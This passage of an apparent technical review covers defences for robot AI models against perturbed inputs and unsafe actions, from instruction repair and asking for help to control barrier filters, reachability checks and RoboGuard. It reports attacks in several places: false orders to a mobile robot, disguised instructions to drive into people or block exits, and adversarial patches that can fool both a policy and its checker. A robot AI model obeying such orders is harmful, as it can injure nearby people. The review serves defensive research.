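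The explanation for the gain is also less certain than the gain itself. Fu and colleagues derive their filter from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing a signal while keeping what a task needs, and say that noisy channels receive weights near zero. But their formula for the weights applies a sigmoid function to the covariance, so a covariance of zero gives a weight of 0.5. Their derivation includes a threshold that could lower this weight, but the formula for the working module omits it.

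StableVLA still fails under strong blur. At the highest blur level, its success rate was 2.4% on object tasks with Gaussian blur and 1.0% on long tasks with motion blur. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels instead of adding independent specks, so a filter designed to remove unrelated signals has little effect, and the image has already lost the detail needed to guide the gripper.

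## Repairing or questioning the input before the robot moves

Training happens before the robot encounters a changed input, so the developer has to guess which changes will matter. Other defences work while the robot is running. When an instruction or image looks doubtful, software can clean it, compare it with another source or refer the decision to a person. Many of these steps work even with a model that the developer cannot retrain. They slow the robot down, because each step has to finish before the arm moves.

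After measuring VIMA's failures, Wu and colleagues proposed five remedies:

- let the robot ask a person for help when it is uncertain;
- train the model on changed inputs;
- add redundant sensors, or ask the user to clarify the instruction again;
- borrow defences from research on adversarial attacks, such as filters that remove a disturbance before it reaches the model;
- put a protective model in front of the robot to restore the original input, using a language model for words and an image-generating model for pictures.

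They tested only the protective model, and only for words.

### Restoring the original instruction

Wu and colleagues used a GPT-based agent as the protective model and gave it 30 example pairs of original and reworded instructions. For each new rewording, the agent guessed the original, and VIMA acted on the guess. The table shows success rates in percent on Visual Manipulation. Each row covers 150 scenarios without repair and 50 with it.

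| Rewording | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| Over fifty words | 66.0 | 92.0 |
| Adjectives replaced | 66.7 | 88.0 |
| Nouns replaced | 66.7 | 86.0 |

With the original instructions, VIMA succeeded in 98% of the 50 scenarios. The average loss after repair is therefore 9 points, although Wu and colleagues report 7. Without repair, the loss was about 30 points, so the agent recovered roughly two thirds of it.

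This was an easy test of repair, because the 30 examples used the same four kinds of rewording that the agent had to undo. VIMA's instructions also follow one pattern (an action, an object and a target) and use a small vocabulary, so the agent only had to find the nearest familiar sentence. A robot in a home has no set of original sentences to match requests against. An agent that turns every odd sentence into a familiar one would also rewrite a request that really is new, a case Wu and colleagues did not test.

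After repair, VIMA succeeded on most of the replaced-adjective and replaced-noun instructions, even though GPT-4-Turbo had judged that only about one in ten of them kept their information. Either the meaning was still recoverable, or the agent had learned from the examples which strange phrase stood for which word.

### Doubting the instruction

Using a repair agent means assuming that a legitimate instruction lies behind the strange one. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) did not assume this in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*. They had GPT-4o steer a small mobile robot towards a red can. In the model's standing prompt, they warned that the human instruction might come from an attacker, and they required every answer to state whether it did. Some of the false orders were crude, such as to drive on until the robot hit an obstacle, and others were subtle, such as to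 turn away if the target appeared in the camera image. Neither kind is a perturbation, because obeying it would change what the robot does.

Even with the defence, GPT-4o flagged only 30% of the crude orders and 32% of the subtle ones, up from 25% and 0% without it. More than 90% of its flags were correct, but this figure overstates how reliable the flags are, because the researchers averaged over several attack rates and gave the most weight to the condition in which every instruction was an attack, where a false alarm is impossible.

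The robot coped with crude orders better than the detection rate suggests. Its score, which combines exploration with task completion, rose from 0.22 to 0.50, the same as with no attack. Under subtle orders, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.23. These gains can't be attributed to the warning alone, because the defended robot also had a record of its earlier commands and a rule against moving too close to obstacles. The defended robot took 6.6 to 7.1 seconds per response, compared with 4.7 for the undefended robot without attacks.

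In a few trials, the defended robot also overreacted to harmless differences in wording, so a defence against false orders can make a robot handle ordinary speech less reliably.

### Painting over what does not matter

For images, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, proposed BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA". It deals with clutter and unfamiliar backgrounds in three steps:

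1. GPT-4o receives the first camera image and the instruction, and lists the things that are irrelevant to the task. A segmentation model then finds the pixels belonging to each one.
2. The software blurs one irrelevant object at a time and runs the VLA again. If the planned movement changes by at least 2 millimetres on average, the VLA is sensitive to that object.
3. An image editor paints over the objects that are both irrelevant and influential, and the VLA acts on the edited image.

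The measure of sensitivity to a region r is

Δ(r) = average of ‖a − ã‖

where a is the gripper's planned displacement with the original image and ã is the displacement with r blurred. The average covers the steps in an action chunk and, if the VLA's output varies by chance, several samples. For backgrounds, the software adds noise instead of blur, uses a threshold of 1 millimetre, and recolours the region until the sensitivity falls below it.

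When Octo, a small VLA, had to place a carrot on a plate with a real arm, five irrelevant objects cut its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA restored the rate to 67%, the same as without clutter, but painting over every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo's training data contained such clutter, so a completely cleared image was less like that data.

OpenVLA's success rate at putting an aubergine in a pot fell from 100% to 60% when distractions were added. BYOVLA raised it by 20 to 25 percentage points, but painting over everything without the sensitivity test did too, so the test showed a benefit on only one of the two models. The gain is also only three or four extra successes in 15 trials. GPT-4o often failed to list the pot lids on the stove, which probably lowered the result.

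Hancock and colleagues report that the probing and editing took about two seconds with Octo, and the GPT-4o query took less than three. They normally did both once, at the start of the task. Guo and colleagues measured a fiftyfold slowdown with BYOVLA, which amounts to roughly nine minutes per episode. Five extra seconds can't account for that, so Guo's team presumably repeated the probing and editing throughout the episode.

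Their results also show that BYOVLA helps with only some disturbances. It raised π0's success by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 with image noise, but lowered it by 7.5 points with altered colours and 4.2 with shifted images. On average, it had no effect on success under disturbances outside the image. When a camera shifts, the objects the robot needs also appear in the wrong place, and removing clutter doesn't correct that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BYOVLA, which was built to deal with irrelevant objects. π0 already succeeded 93.1% of the time with those in view, so there was little to repair.

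Editing the image also creates a danger that success rates don't measure. An object that is irrelevant to the task can still be in the arm's way. Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that did not change the path the arm had to take, and nothing else in the scene moved. If the editor removed a glass or a person's hand from the image, the VLA would plan its movement as if the space were empty.

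### A second sensor

Wu and colleagues suggest redundant sensors, which let the robot use another measurement instead of guessing. If each of two cameras gives a misleading image 1% of the time, and these failures are independent, both images will be misleading at once only 0.01% of the time.

Failures often share a cause, however. Low sun can dazzle both cameras, and one electrical fault can disable both. If such a shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time, the probability that both cameras fail is

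0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011

or 0.11%, which is eleven times the earlier figure. Adding a third camera of the same kind would barely reduce it. A camera and a laser rangefinder have fewer weaknesses in common, so combining different kinds of sensor usually gains more than duplicating one.

When two sensors disagree, the robot can tell that one is faulty but not which one, so it must stop or consult a third. A VLA normally feeds all its images into one network without checking whether they agree. The network has learned from demonstrations how much to rely on each image. When the main camera moved, a wrist camera greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, but the rate stayed far below its level with both views unchanged, so the model did not simply switch to the good camera. An attacker can remove this benefit with a patch that appears in both views.

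### Asking a person

Software can also leave the doubtful input alone and let a person decide. Knowing when to ask is difficult because an LLM can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an influential early method for deciding when a robot that uses an LLM as a planner should ask.

The LLM writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "none of these". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each option's letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a length bias, since the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

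The scores need not be accurate. KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past cases whose right answer a person has already supplied. Let N be the number of cases and ε the share of failures the user will tolerate. For each case i, the software calculates

κᵢ = 1 − (score of the right option)

KnowNo sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is called q̂. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise.

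As an invented example, suppose ε = 0.2 and the right options in nine past cases scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-smallest κ is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. A user now says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter. The plastic bowl scores 0.48, the metal one scores 0.41, and every other option scores below 0.10. Both bowls are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the user had said "plastic bowl" and only that option had passed, with a score of 0.88, the robot would have acted.

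The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the right option's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. KnowNo drops the right option only if its score is one of the two lowest, which happens at most 20% of the time. The list therefore contains the right option at least 80% of the time, averaged over possible calibration sets. To make the guarantee hold for a single calibration set with 99% confidence, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter setting. For plans with several steps, they represented each past run by its least confident step, so one threshold covers the whole run.

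The guarantee still holds with a weak LLM, but the robot asks for help more often. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L. With GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of the question, it still met the target but asked in 86% of cases.

In a physical experiment, a robot using KnowNo sorted toy food while knowing only some of the user's preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so a robot with clearer orders would presumably ask fewer questions.

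### When the new case is unlike the old ones

The argument about ranks fails if the new case comes from a different source than the calibration cases, and a perturbation can have that effect. Suppose users in the bowl example start using phrases that do not appear in the calibration cases, and the right step now scores below 0.30 in four cases out of ten. The list then contains the right step only 60% of the time, although the calculation still gives 80%.

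If a perturbation makes the LLM less certain and two wrong options pass the threshold, the robot asks, which takes some of the user's time but lets them stop the robot. The method fails if the perturbation makes the LLM confident in a wrong option. If only the metal bowl passes, with a score of 0.85, the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking.

Rewording does not cause this harm if the calibration cases include it. Some instructions in Ren and colleagues' simulated tasks called a bowl a "receptacle", and KnowNo stayed close to its target because the calibration cases contained such instructions too. Labelling 400 cases took between 1.5 and 4 hours, so a developer could realistically recalibrate after a known change, such as a new camera.

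A developer could also give more weight to past cases that resemble the current conditions, a method called shift-aware calibration. This requires an estimate of how the conditions have changed. It gives little protection against an attacker who looks for the worst wording after the developer has set the threshold, because the attacker's inputs don't come from any source the developer can sample.

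Bad sensing causes the same problem earlier in the process. KnowNo's LLM receives the scene as text, for example from an object detector. If glare makes the detector list the metal bowl as plastic, the LLM scores its options using the wrong description. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a correct description, a robot that can carry out the chosen step and a person who answers faithfully. In the kitchen tests on a real robot, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time.

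### Learned checkers for proposed movements

KnowNo doesn't carry over directly to a VLA, because a VLA's options are lists of coordinates, which a person can't choose between as they could between two bowls. Researchers have instead trained networks to judge a proposed movement before the robot makes it. These networks learn from examples which movements tend to go wrong, rather than applying explicit safety rules as a filter does.

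In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 1.28 million action chunks from simulated LIBERO runs. A separate critic network estimated how much each chunk improved the robot's chance of success, with penalties for chunks that came shortly before a failure. They labeled chunks below a set score invalid. The label therefore mostly reflects progress on the task, although collisions and dropped objects also lower the score.

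The trained checker receives the instruction, the images, the arm's position and the proposed chunk. On held-out chunks, it caught 98% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. The share of its alarms that are false depends on how common invalid chunks are. They made up about 5% of the original data, so out of 1,000 such chunks the checker would reject 49 of the 50 invalid ones and about 47 of the 950 valid ones, and nearly half of its alarms would be false. In Sun and colleagues' test, 72% of alarms were correct because a larger share of the chunks were invalid. They describe that share as one-fifth, but their reported rates imply about one in nine.

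A false alarm does little harm in this system because the VLA just generates another chunk. It would be much more disruptive if every alarm summoned a person. The VLA gets up to five attempts, and if the checker rejects them all, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. The robot also takes its first 20 steps unchecked. So although Pre-VLA catches 98% of invalid chunks, the robot may still carry out more than 2% of them, and Pre-VLA can't serve as an emergency stop.

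Success across four sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, with 10,000 episodes per set. Choosing at random among several proposals did not consistently help, so the improvement came from the checker's selections. Most episodes still failed, because a checker can only choose among movements that the VLA proposes. On six tasks that the VLA already did well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7%. Each check took 184 milliseconds, and the checks and extra proposals together raised the average time per decision from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

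*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presented a much faster checker called HDH. π0.5 proposes two action chunks, and a network with 845,000 parameters predicts which is more likely to succeed. The network learned from π0.5's own runs, 100 per task in simulation, labelled only by whether they finally succeeded or failed. It also uses up to three earlier rounds of images and movements, which helps it recognise an attempt that has already failed.

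HDH always picks one of two chunks, even if both are bad, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. On four simulated tasks, it raised success from 78.8% to 82.3% and added 5.4% to the median time per decision. GPT-6 Astra, given the same choice, took 7.4 seconds instead of 0.7 and did no better. On a physical arm, HDH raised the number of successes from 67 to 101 out of 150 trials, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance.

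Neither team tested its checker with reworded instructions, moved cameras or patches. Sun and colleagues warn that the critic's labels may be biased when conditions differ greatly from those in training, and they leave a checker that recalibrates itself during operation to future work. Patches are a specific concern for HDH because Hsieh and colleagues save time by feeding it image features from π0.5's own encoder. A patch that corrupts those features would mislead both the policy and its checker.

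## Checking every action outside the model

A safety filter enforces a rule written by an engineer, such as "keep the gripper ten centimetres from the glass", whereas checkers such as Pre-VLA and HDH are learned. The filter checks each action before it reaches the motors, and changes or blocks any that would break the rule.

The main argument for a filter is that it works regardless of why the model went wrong. Unlike training, it doesn't require the developer to guess which inputs the model will meet. It checks only the model's output, which for a robot arm is usually about seven numbers per step. A reworded instruction, an adversarial patch and a hallucinated object can all send the gripper into the same glass, and each time the filter only has to compare the proposed movement with the glass's position. The filter also doesn't change the model, so a developer can keep using it when a newer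 model comes out.

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, puts the point formally: a model can give an action a high probability without the action being safe. Or, who runs the company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot that wants to drive at v = 1.2 m/s. Its sensing and control take τ = 0.25 s, its brakes slow it by a = 1.6 m/s², and it needs a margin of 0.2 m. To stop, it needs

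v·τ + v²/(2a) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

If the robot can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, the check must block the command or reduce the commanded speed to about 1.04 m/s. The model's confidence does not change this limit, because the calculation uses nothing from inside the model.

Training alone leaves collisions that such a check could prevent. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks, 60 of them physical, in which an attempt ends and counts as a failure if the robot breaks a safety rule. The best of the eight VLAs tested, π0.5, completed between 35.3% and 88.7% of attempts, depending on the type and difficulty of the task. On tasks where the arm had to avoid a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of attempts after training on 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and in 10.0% after training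 on 500. A conventional motion planner had no collisions and completed 87.0% of attempts, compared with 51.3% for π0.5. The planner had an unfair advantage, because the simulator gave it the exact position of everything in the scene. But the comparison shows that once the positions are known, ordinary geometry prevents collisions that persisted after training on ten times as many demonstrations.

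Cui and colleagues also found that collisions can increase while the success rate hardly changes. When they rearranged the objects on a table, π0.5's success rate fell from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

A filter prevents only the harms that its rule describes. In many of the failures that Cui and colleagues examined, the arm made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object, so a collision filter would have allowed all of those grasps. Such a filter can make the robot's mistakes less dangerous, but it can't determine what the user meant.

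### Control barrier functions

Most filters for robot arms use a control barrier function. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and u the action, for instance the gripper's velocity. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, which defines the safe set

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

The filter has to keep the state inside C. Waiting until h reaches zero would be too late, because the robot could arrive at the boundary at full speed. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall, and makes the limit stricter as h gets smaller:

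ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is called the gain. To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply h by e^{γt} and differentiate:

d/dt (h·e^{γt}) = (ḣ + γh)·e^{γt} ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^{−γt}

If h starts above zero, the right-hand side stays above zero forever. The robot can creep towards the boundary but can't cross it.

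Many actions usually satisfy the condition. The filter takes the one closest to what the model proposed:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_model‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

If the action is the velocity itself, then ḣ = ∇h·u, where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. The condition then divides the possible actions along a flat boundary, and the nearest permitted one has a simple formula. When ∇h·u_model + γh is negative,

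u_safe = u_model − [(∇h·u_model + γh) / ‖∇h‖²]·∇h

Otherwise the action passes unchanged.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle and must stay at least 0.1 m away, with a gain of 2 per second. Then h = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 m. Driving towards the obstacle at speed v makes h fall at that speed, so ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 m/s

If the model outputs a forward speed of 1.2 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.8 m/s. If the model also outputs a sideways speed of 0.3 m/s, the filter leaves that part unchanged, because moving sideways doesn't change h here. The filter allows reversing at any speed.

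The limit falls as the robot gets closer, and the gain determines how late the filter steps in:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Speed limit, gain 2 | Speed limit, gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | 0.80 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

With a gain of 10, a robot approaching at 1.2 m/s is not slowed until it is 0.22 m away, and then it has to brake at γv = 12 m/s². The derivation ignores this problem because it assumes the robot can change velocity instantly. Or's warehouse robot can brake at only 1.6 m/s², so at that speed it would need either a gain of no more than 1.33 per second or a function h that takes its speed into account.

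### AEGIS: a filter for a vision-language-action model

Applying this to a VLA is harder than the example suggests. The filter needs the obstacle's position, but a VLA's input is only pixels. An arm also has to touch some of the objects in front of it, so a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would keep the arm away from the bowl it was supposed to pick up.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS that uses other models to solve both problems. At the start, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V receives the instruction and a camera image and outputs the name of the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector then finds the carton in the image. The software uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to turn the carton's region of the image into a cloud of points in space, discards outliers and fits the smallest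 ellipsoid around the rest.

A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. AEGIS places a plane against this ellipsoid and defines h as the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they cannot touch. The software rotates the plane as the arm moves so that the filter doesn't block more movements than necessary. Each correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, while the VLA takes about 47 times as long to compute its actions.

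To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either next to the target or directly in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 episodes for each method. π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes, and with AEGIS it did so in 68.9%. The success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. On the long tasks, collisions became much rarer, but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

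Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. About three in ten episodes still ended with a collision, and they attribute most of these to errors in identifying the object or fitting the ellipsoids. The proof also covers only the gripper and a single obstacle, so the forearm can knock a glass off the table even when every assumption holds.

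Two later teams reran AEGIS and got similar results, with no collision in 73.0% and 69.3% of episodes, so the benefit does not depend on the developers' own test. Both teams changed how AEGIS identifies the hazard, one by using a different vision-language model and the other by supplying the correct answer.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guides the filter using the VLA's own attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image it is using. This removes the need for a separate model to find hazards. But the filter shares HDH's weakness, because one patch could mislead both the filter and the VLA.

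### Protecting the rest of the arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. Their software divides the space around the robot into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

∇²h = f, with f < 0, and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

The same equation describes heat. If something warms a room evenly while the obstacles' surfaces stay at zero degrees, every point of free space ends up above zero, and the temperature falls smoothly towards the obstacles. That temperature can serve as h for any number of obstacles of any shape, with no need to fit an ellipsoid to each.

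The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points spread over the arm's surface. The software enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between these points to cover the gaps. When the gripper closes on an object, the software adds points for that object too.

The equation takes time to solve, which matters if a person may reach into the workspace. With one-centimetre cells throughout, an update took 262 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds by using one-centimetre cells only around the task and three-centimetre cells for most of the space.

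They compared their filter with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, again with 1,600 episodes per method. The figures are percentages of episodes.

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
| AEGIS | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7 | 52.2 | 38.0 |
| VLPSA | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

VLPSA had a collision rate of 8.8%, about a third of AEGIS's 27.0%. Most of that reduction came from protecting the held object. But the robot completed fewer tasks with VLPSA, so AEGIS would look better on success rate alone. The two filters did about equally well on tasks completed without a collision. Someone who cares mainly about finished work would choose AEGIS, but if the robot works next to people, they would probably accept the unfinished tasks in return for fewer collisions.

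*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS more modestly. Its filter puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows a moving hazard by tracking points on it in the camera image. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate with stationary hazards from 31.3% to 25.2%. In six simulated conditions, five of them with moving hazards, the complete system lowered the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%. In tests on a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

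These collision rates include very light contact, because SafeLIBERO records a collision when the hazard moves by more than a millimetre. A filter can also make a collision less severe without preventing it. With stationary hazards, the unfiltered robot typically pushed the hazard 148 mm. With all five ellipsoids active, it typically pushed the hazard 33 mm in the collisions that remained.

When several safety constraints apply at once, there may be no action that satisfies them all. Agarwal's program then carries out the model's original action, so it gives no protection in these cases. Agarwal therefore presents the lower collision rate as a measured result, not a guarantee.

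### Filtering a whole action chunk

If a filter corrects each action in a chunk separately, the corrections can make the arm jitter. Cui and colleagues propose correcting the whole chunk together. For a chunk of H actions, the filter chooses u₀ to u_{H−1} to minimise

Σ‖uₖ − uₖ,model‖² + λ·Σ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖² + ρ·Σξₖ

subject, at every step k, to

h(zₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(zₖ) − ξₖ, with ξₖ ≥ 0

The first sum keeps the chunk close to the model's proposal, and the second keeps it smooth. The state zₖ is the robot's predicted position after k actions, and h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety distance. The constraint is the barrier condition for a robot that acts in steps. With γ = 0.1, for example, h may shrink by at most 10% per step.

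The terms ξₖ let the filter break the constraint, with a penalty set by ρ. The calculation therefore always has a solution, which avoids Agarwal's problem of having no permitted action. But the filter may select an unsafe action if the safe ones are too far from the model's proposal. A large ρ makes this rare but doesn't rule it out.

The evidence for this filter is thin. Cui and colleagues show it on one physical task, in which π0 had to move a blue bowl to a white plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it when the filter was on. They give no collision or success rates for the filter, and the rates in their benchmark are all for models running without one.

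Wilkinson and colleagues object that a filter acting only on chunks can't react to something that enters the workspace while the arm is carrying one out. Their solution keeps the advantage of the chunk by treating it as a path to follow. A filter running 150 times a second on the physical arm sets how closely the arm can follow that path at each moment. The arm leaves the path when a hand comes near and returns to it afterwards.

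Software can also apply the barrier while the model is still producing the chunk. π0.5, like π0, refines a chunk over several steps, so the software can steer it away from obstacles before it is finished. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes were collision-free and 81.6% were successful with this method, better than correcting one action at a time. However, the software needs access to the model's internal steps, so it won't work with every model a developer might buy.

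### Checking everywhere the robot could end up

A barrier function restricts the robot's motion at each moment. Reachability analysis checks a plan in advance by calculating every position the robot could reach while following it, allowing for uncertainty about how the robot moves. If none of those positions overlaps an obstacle, the plan is safe.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to wheeled robots that GPT-4o steers directly. The model receives the robot's position, its laser distance readings and the distance to the goal, and outputs a speed and a turning rate for each of the next three to five steps.

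Engineers normally calculate a reachable set from equations that describe the robot. Hafez and colleagues used recordings instead. They drove the robot around an empty space for 600 steps and recorded what each command did. For every planned step, the software fits a simple linear model to the recordings and calculates

next set = fitted model applied to the current set and action + noise + fitting error + allowance for gaps in the recordings

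Adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other, so the result grows with each source of uncertainty. The last term allows for situations that lie between recorded ones. If no situation is further than δ from a recorded one, and L limits how sharply the robot's response can change, the allowance is Lδ/2 in each direction. The calculated set is an over-approximation, so it contains every position the robot could reach and some it could not.

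In an invented example, a robot plans three steps of 0.3 m straight ahead, and the three sources of uncertainty together add 0.04 m in each direction per step. After the third step, the robot could be anywhere between 0.78 m and 1.02 m from its start. A wall 1.0 m away falls inside this range, so the plan fails the check, even though the best estimate of the robot's position, 0.9 m, is short of the wall.

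When a plan fails, the software calculates how each action affects the overlap, adjusts the actions to remove it and checks the new plan. If it can't find a safe version in time, it discards the plan and the robot continues with the last one that passed. However badly GPT-4o plans, the robot never has to carry out an unchecked action, because every approved plan ends with the robot at a standstill. At the start, the robot can stay where it is. After that, it always has either a newly approved plan or the rest of an older one to follow.

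The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- obstacles do not move;
- the robot senses all of them instantly;
- the noise has a known limit, and the recordings are good enough to give reliable values for L and δ;
- the robot can brake to a stop within a known number of steps and stay there.

The first two exclude most places with people in them. Hafez and colleagues point to related methods for moving obstacles and note that a robot with limited sensors can calculate the minimum distance at which it must detect an obstacle.

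They tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house, and on a physical JetRacer, a model car. No collisions occurred. Checking a three-step plan with three obstacles took 0.04 seconds, and a ten-step plan with five obstacles took 0.22 seconds. GPT-4o could supply at most about 1.5 plans per second, so the check was not the bottleneck. The robot could pass within 0.1 m of an obstacle, whereas with a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead, it needed 0.5 m of clearance and still had some collisions.

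These results show that the method can work, but not how reliably, because Hafez and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how often the robot reached its goal. The JetRacer also got its position from ten motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, which few real workplaces have. Changing the wording of the prompt affected how well GPT-4o planned, and some wordings made it fail altogether. The check prevents such a failure from causing a collision, but the robot still doesn't reach its goal.

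### Rules that depend on the scene

Barrier functions and reachable sets both require someone to specify what is dangerous. This is easy for collisions, but other dangers depend on the surroundings, as when a robot next to a cliff receives an order to move forward.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to protect against dangers like this in robots that use an LLM as a planner. The developer gives RoboGuard general rules in ordinary words. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A separate LLM receives these rules, a list of the robot's abilities, and a map of the places and objects the robot has detected. It never receives the user's instructions, so a cleverly worded order cannot influence it directly.

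This protected LLM works through the rules one at a time and turns each into a constraint on the current scene. It writes them in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. Suppose the map shows a person in region 2 and an open pit in region 3. The rules might then become

φ_safe = always not goto(region_2) ∧ always not goto(region_3)

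where ∧ means "and". An exact language has the advantage that an ordinary program can check a plan against it. RoboGuard converts the constraints into a finite-state machine, a diagram of safe and unsafe conditions with arrows between them, and follows the arrows for each action in the plan. The plan "go to region 1, then region 3" breaks the rule at its second step.

RoboGuard then replaces the failed plan. Ravichandran and colleagues say that the replacement keeps as much of the original as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns the proposed plan only if all of it passes. Otherwise, it returns just the safety constraints. They prove that the result obeys φ_safe whatever the planner proposed, but whether φ_safe is right still depends on an LLM's judgement.

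The researchers tested RoboGuard with disguised orders for seven harmful acts, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone. They wrote ten versions of each order and tried every version in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per type of attack. With the most effective disguise, the unprotected planner produced an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and all ten ordinary tasks still worked.

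Those attackers had prepared their orders without access to RoboGuard. When the attack could adapt to RoboGuard's responses, 2.5% of attempts succeeded, and when it also had access to the map and the constraints, 5.2% did. Adversarial training lost much more of its protection on long tasks when patches were designed against the trained model. RoboGuard probably lost less because the attacker can change only the instruction, which the protected LLM doesn't receive.

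Failures occurred when the protected LLM missed a constraint or got one wrong, for instance when it did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In the office building, the attack succeeded in 4.3% of trials with step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it. Making the model's answers more random did not change the first figure but doubled the second.

On a physical wheeled robot, the same disguise succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. With so few trials, the true success rate with RoboGuard could be as high as about 8%. In one run, the order was to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and stopped it from approaching.

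RoboGuard needs a plan made of named actions, which a VLA doesn't produce. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a way to give a VLA both kinds of protection. A slow loop runs about once a second and uses language models to monitor the scene and turn instructions into signal temporal logic, a version of the same language for measured quantities. One such rule might be

always (distance to the person ≥ 0.5 m)

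which is already a barrier function, with h equal to the distance minus 0.5. A fast loop then enforces it on every action. The weak point is the time between updates. Someone walking at normal speed covers more than a metre in a second, and until the slow loop has written a rule for that person, the fast filter can only apply the rules it already has.

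## Proving that a bounded change cannot alter the action

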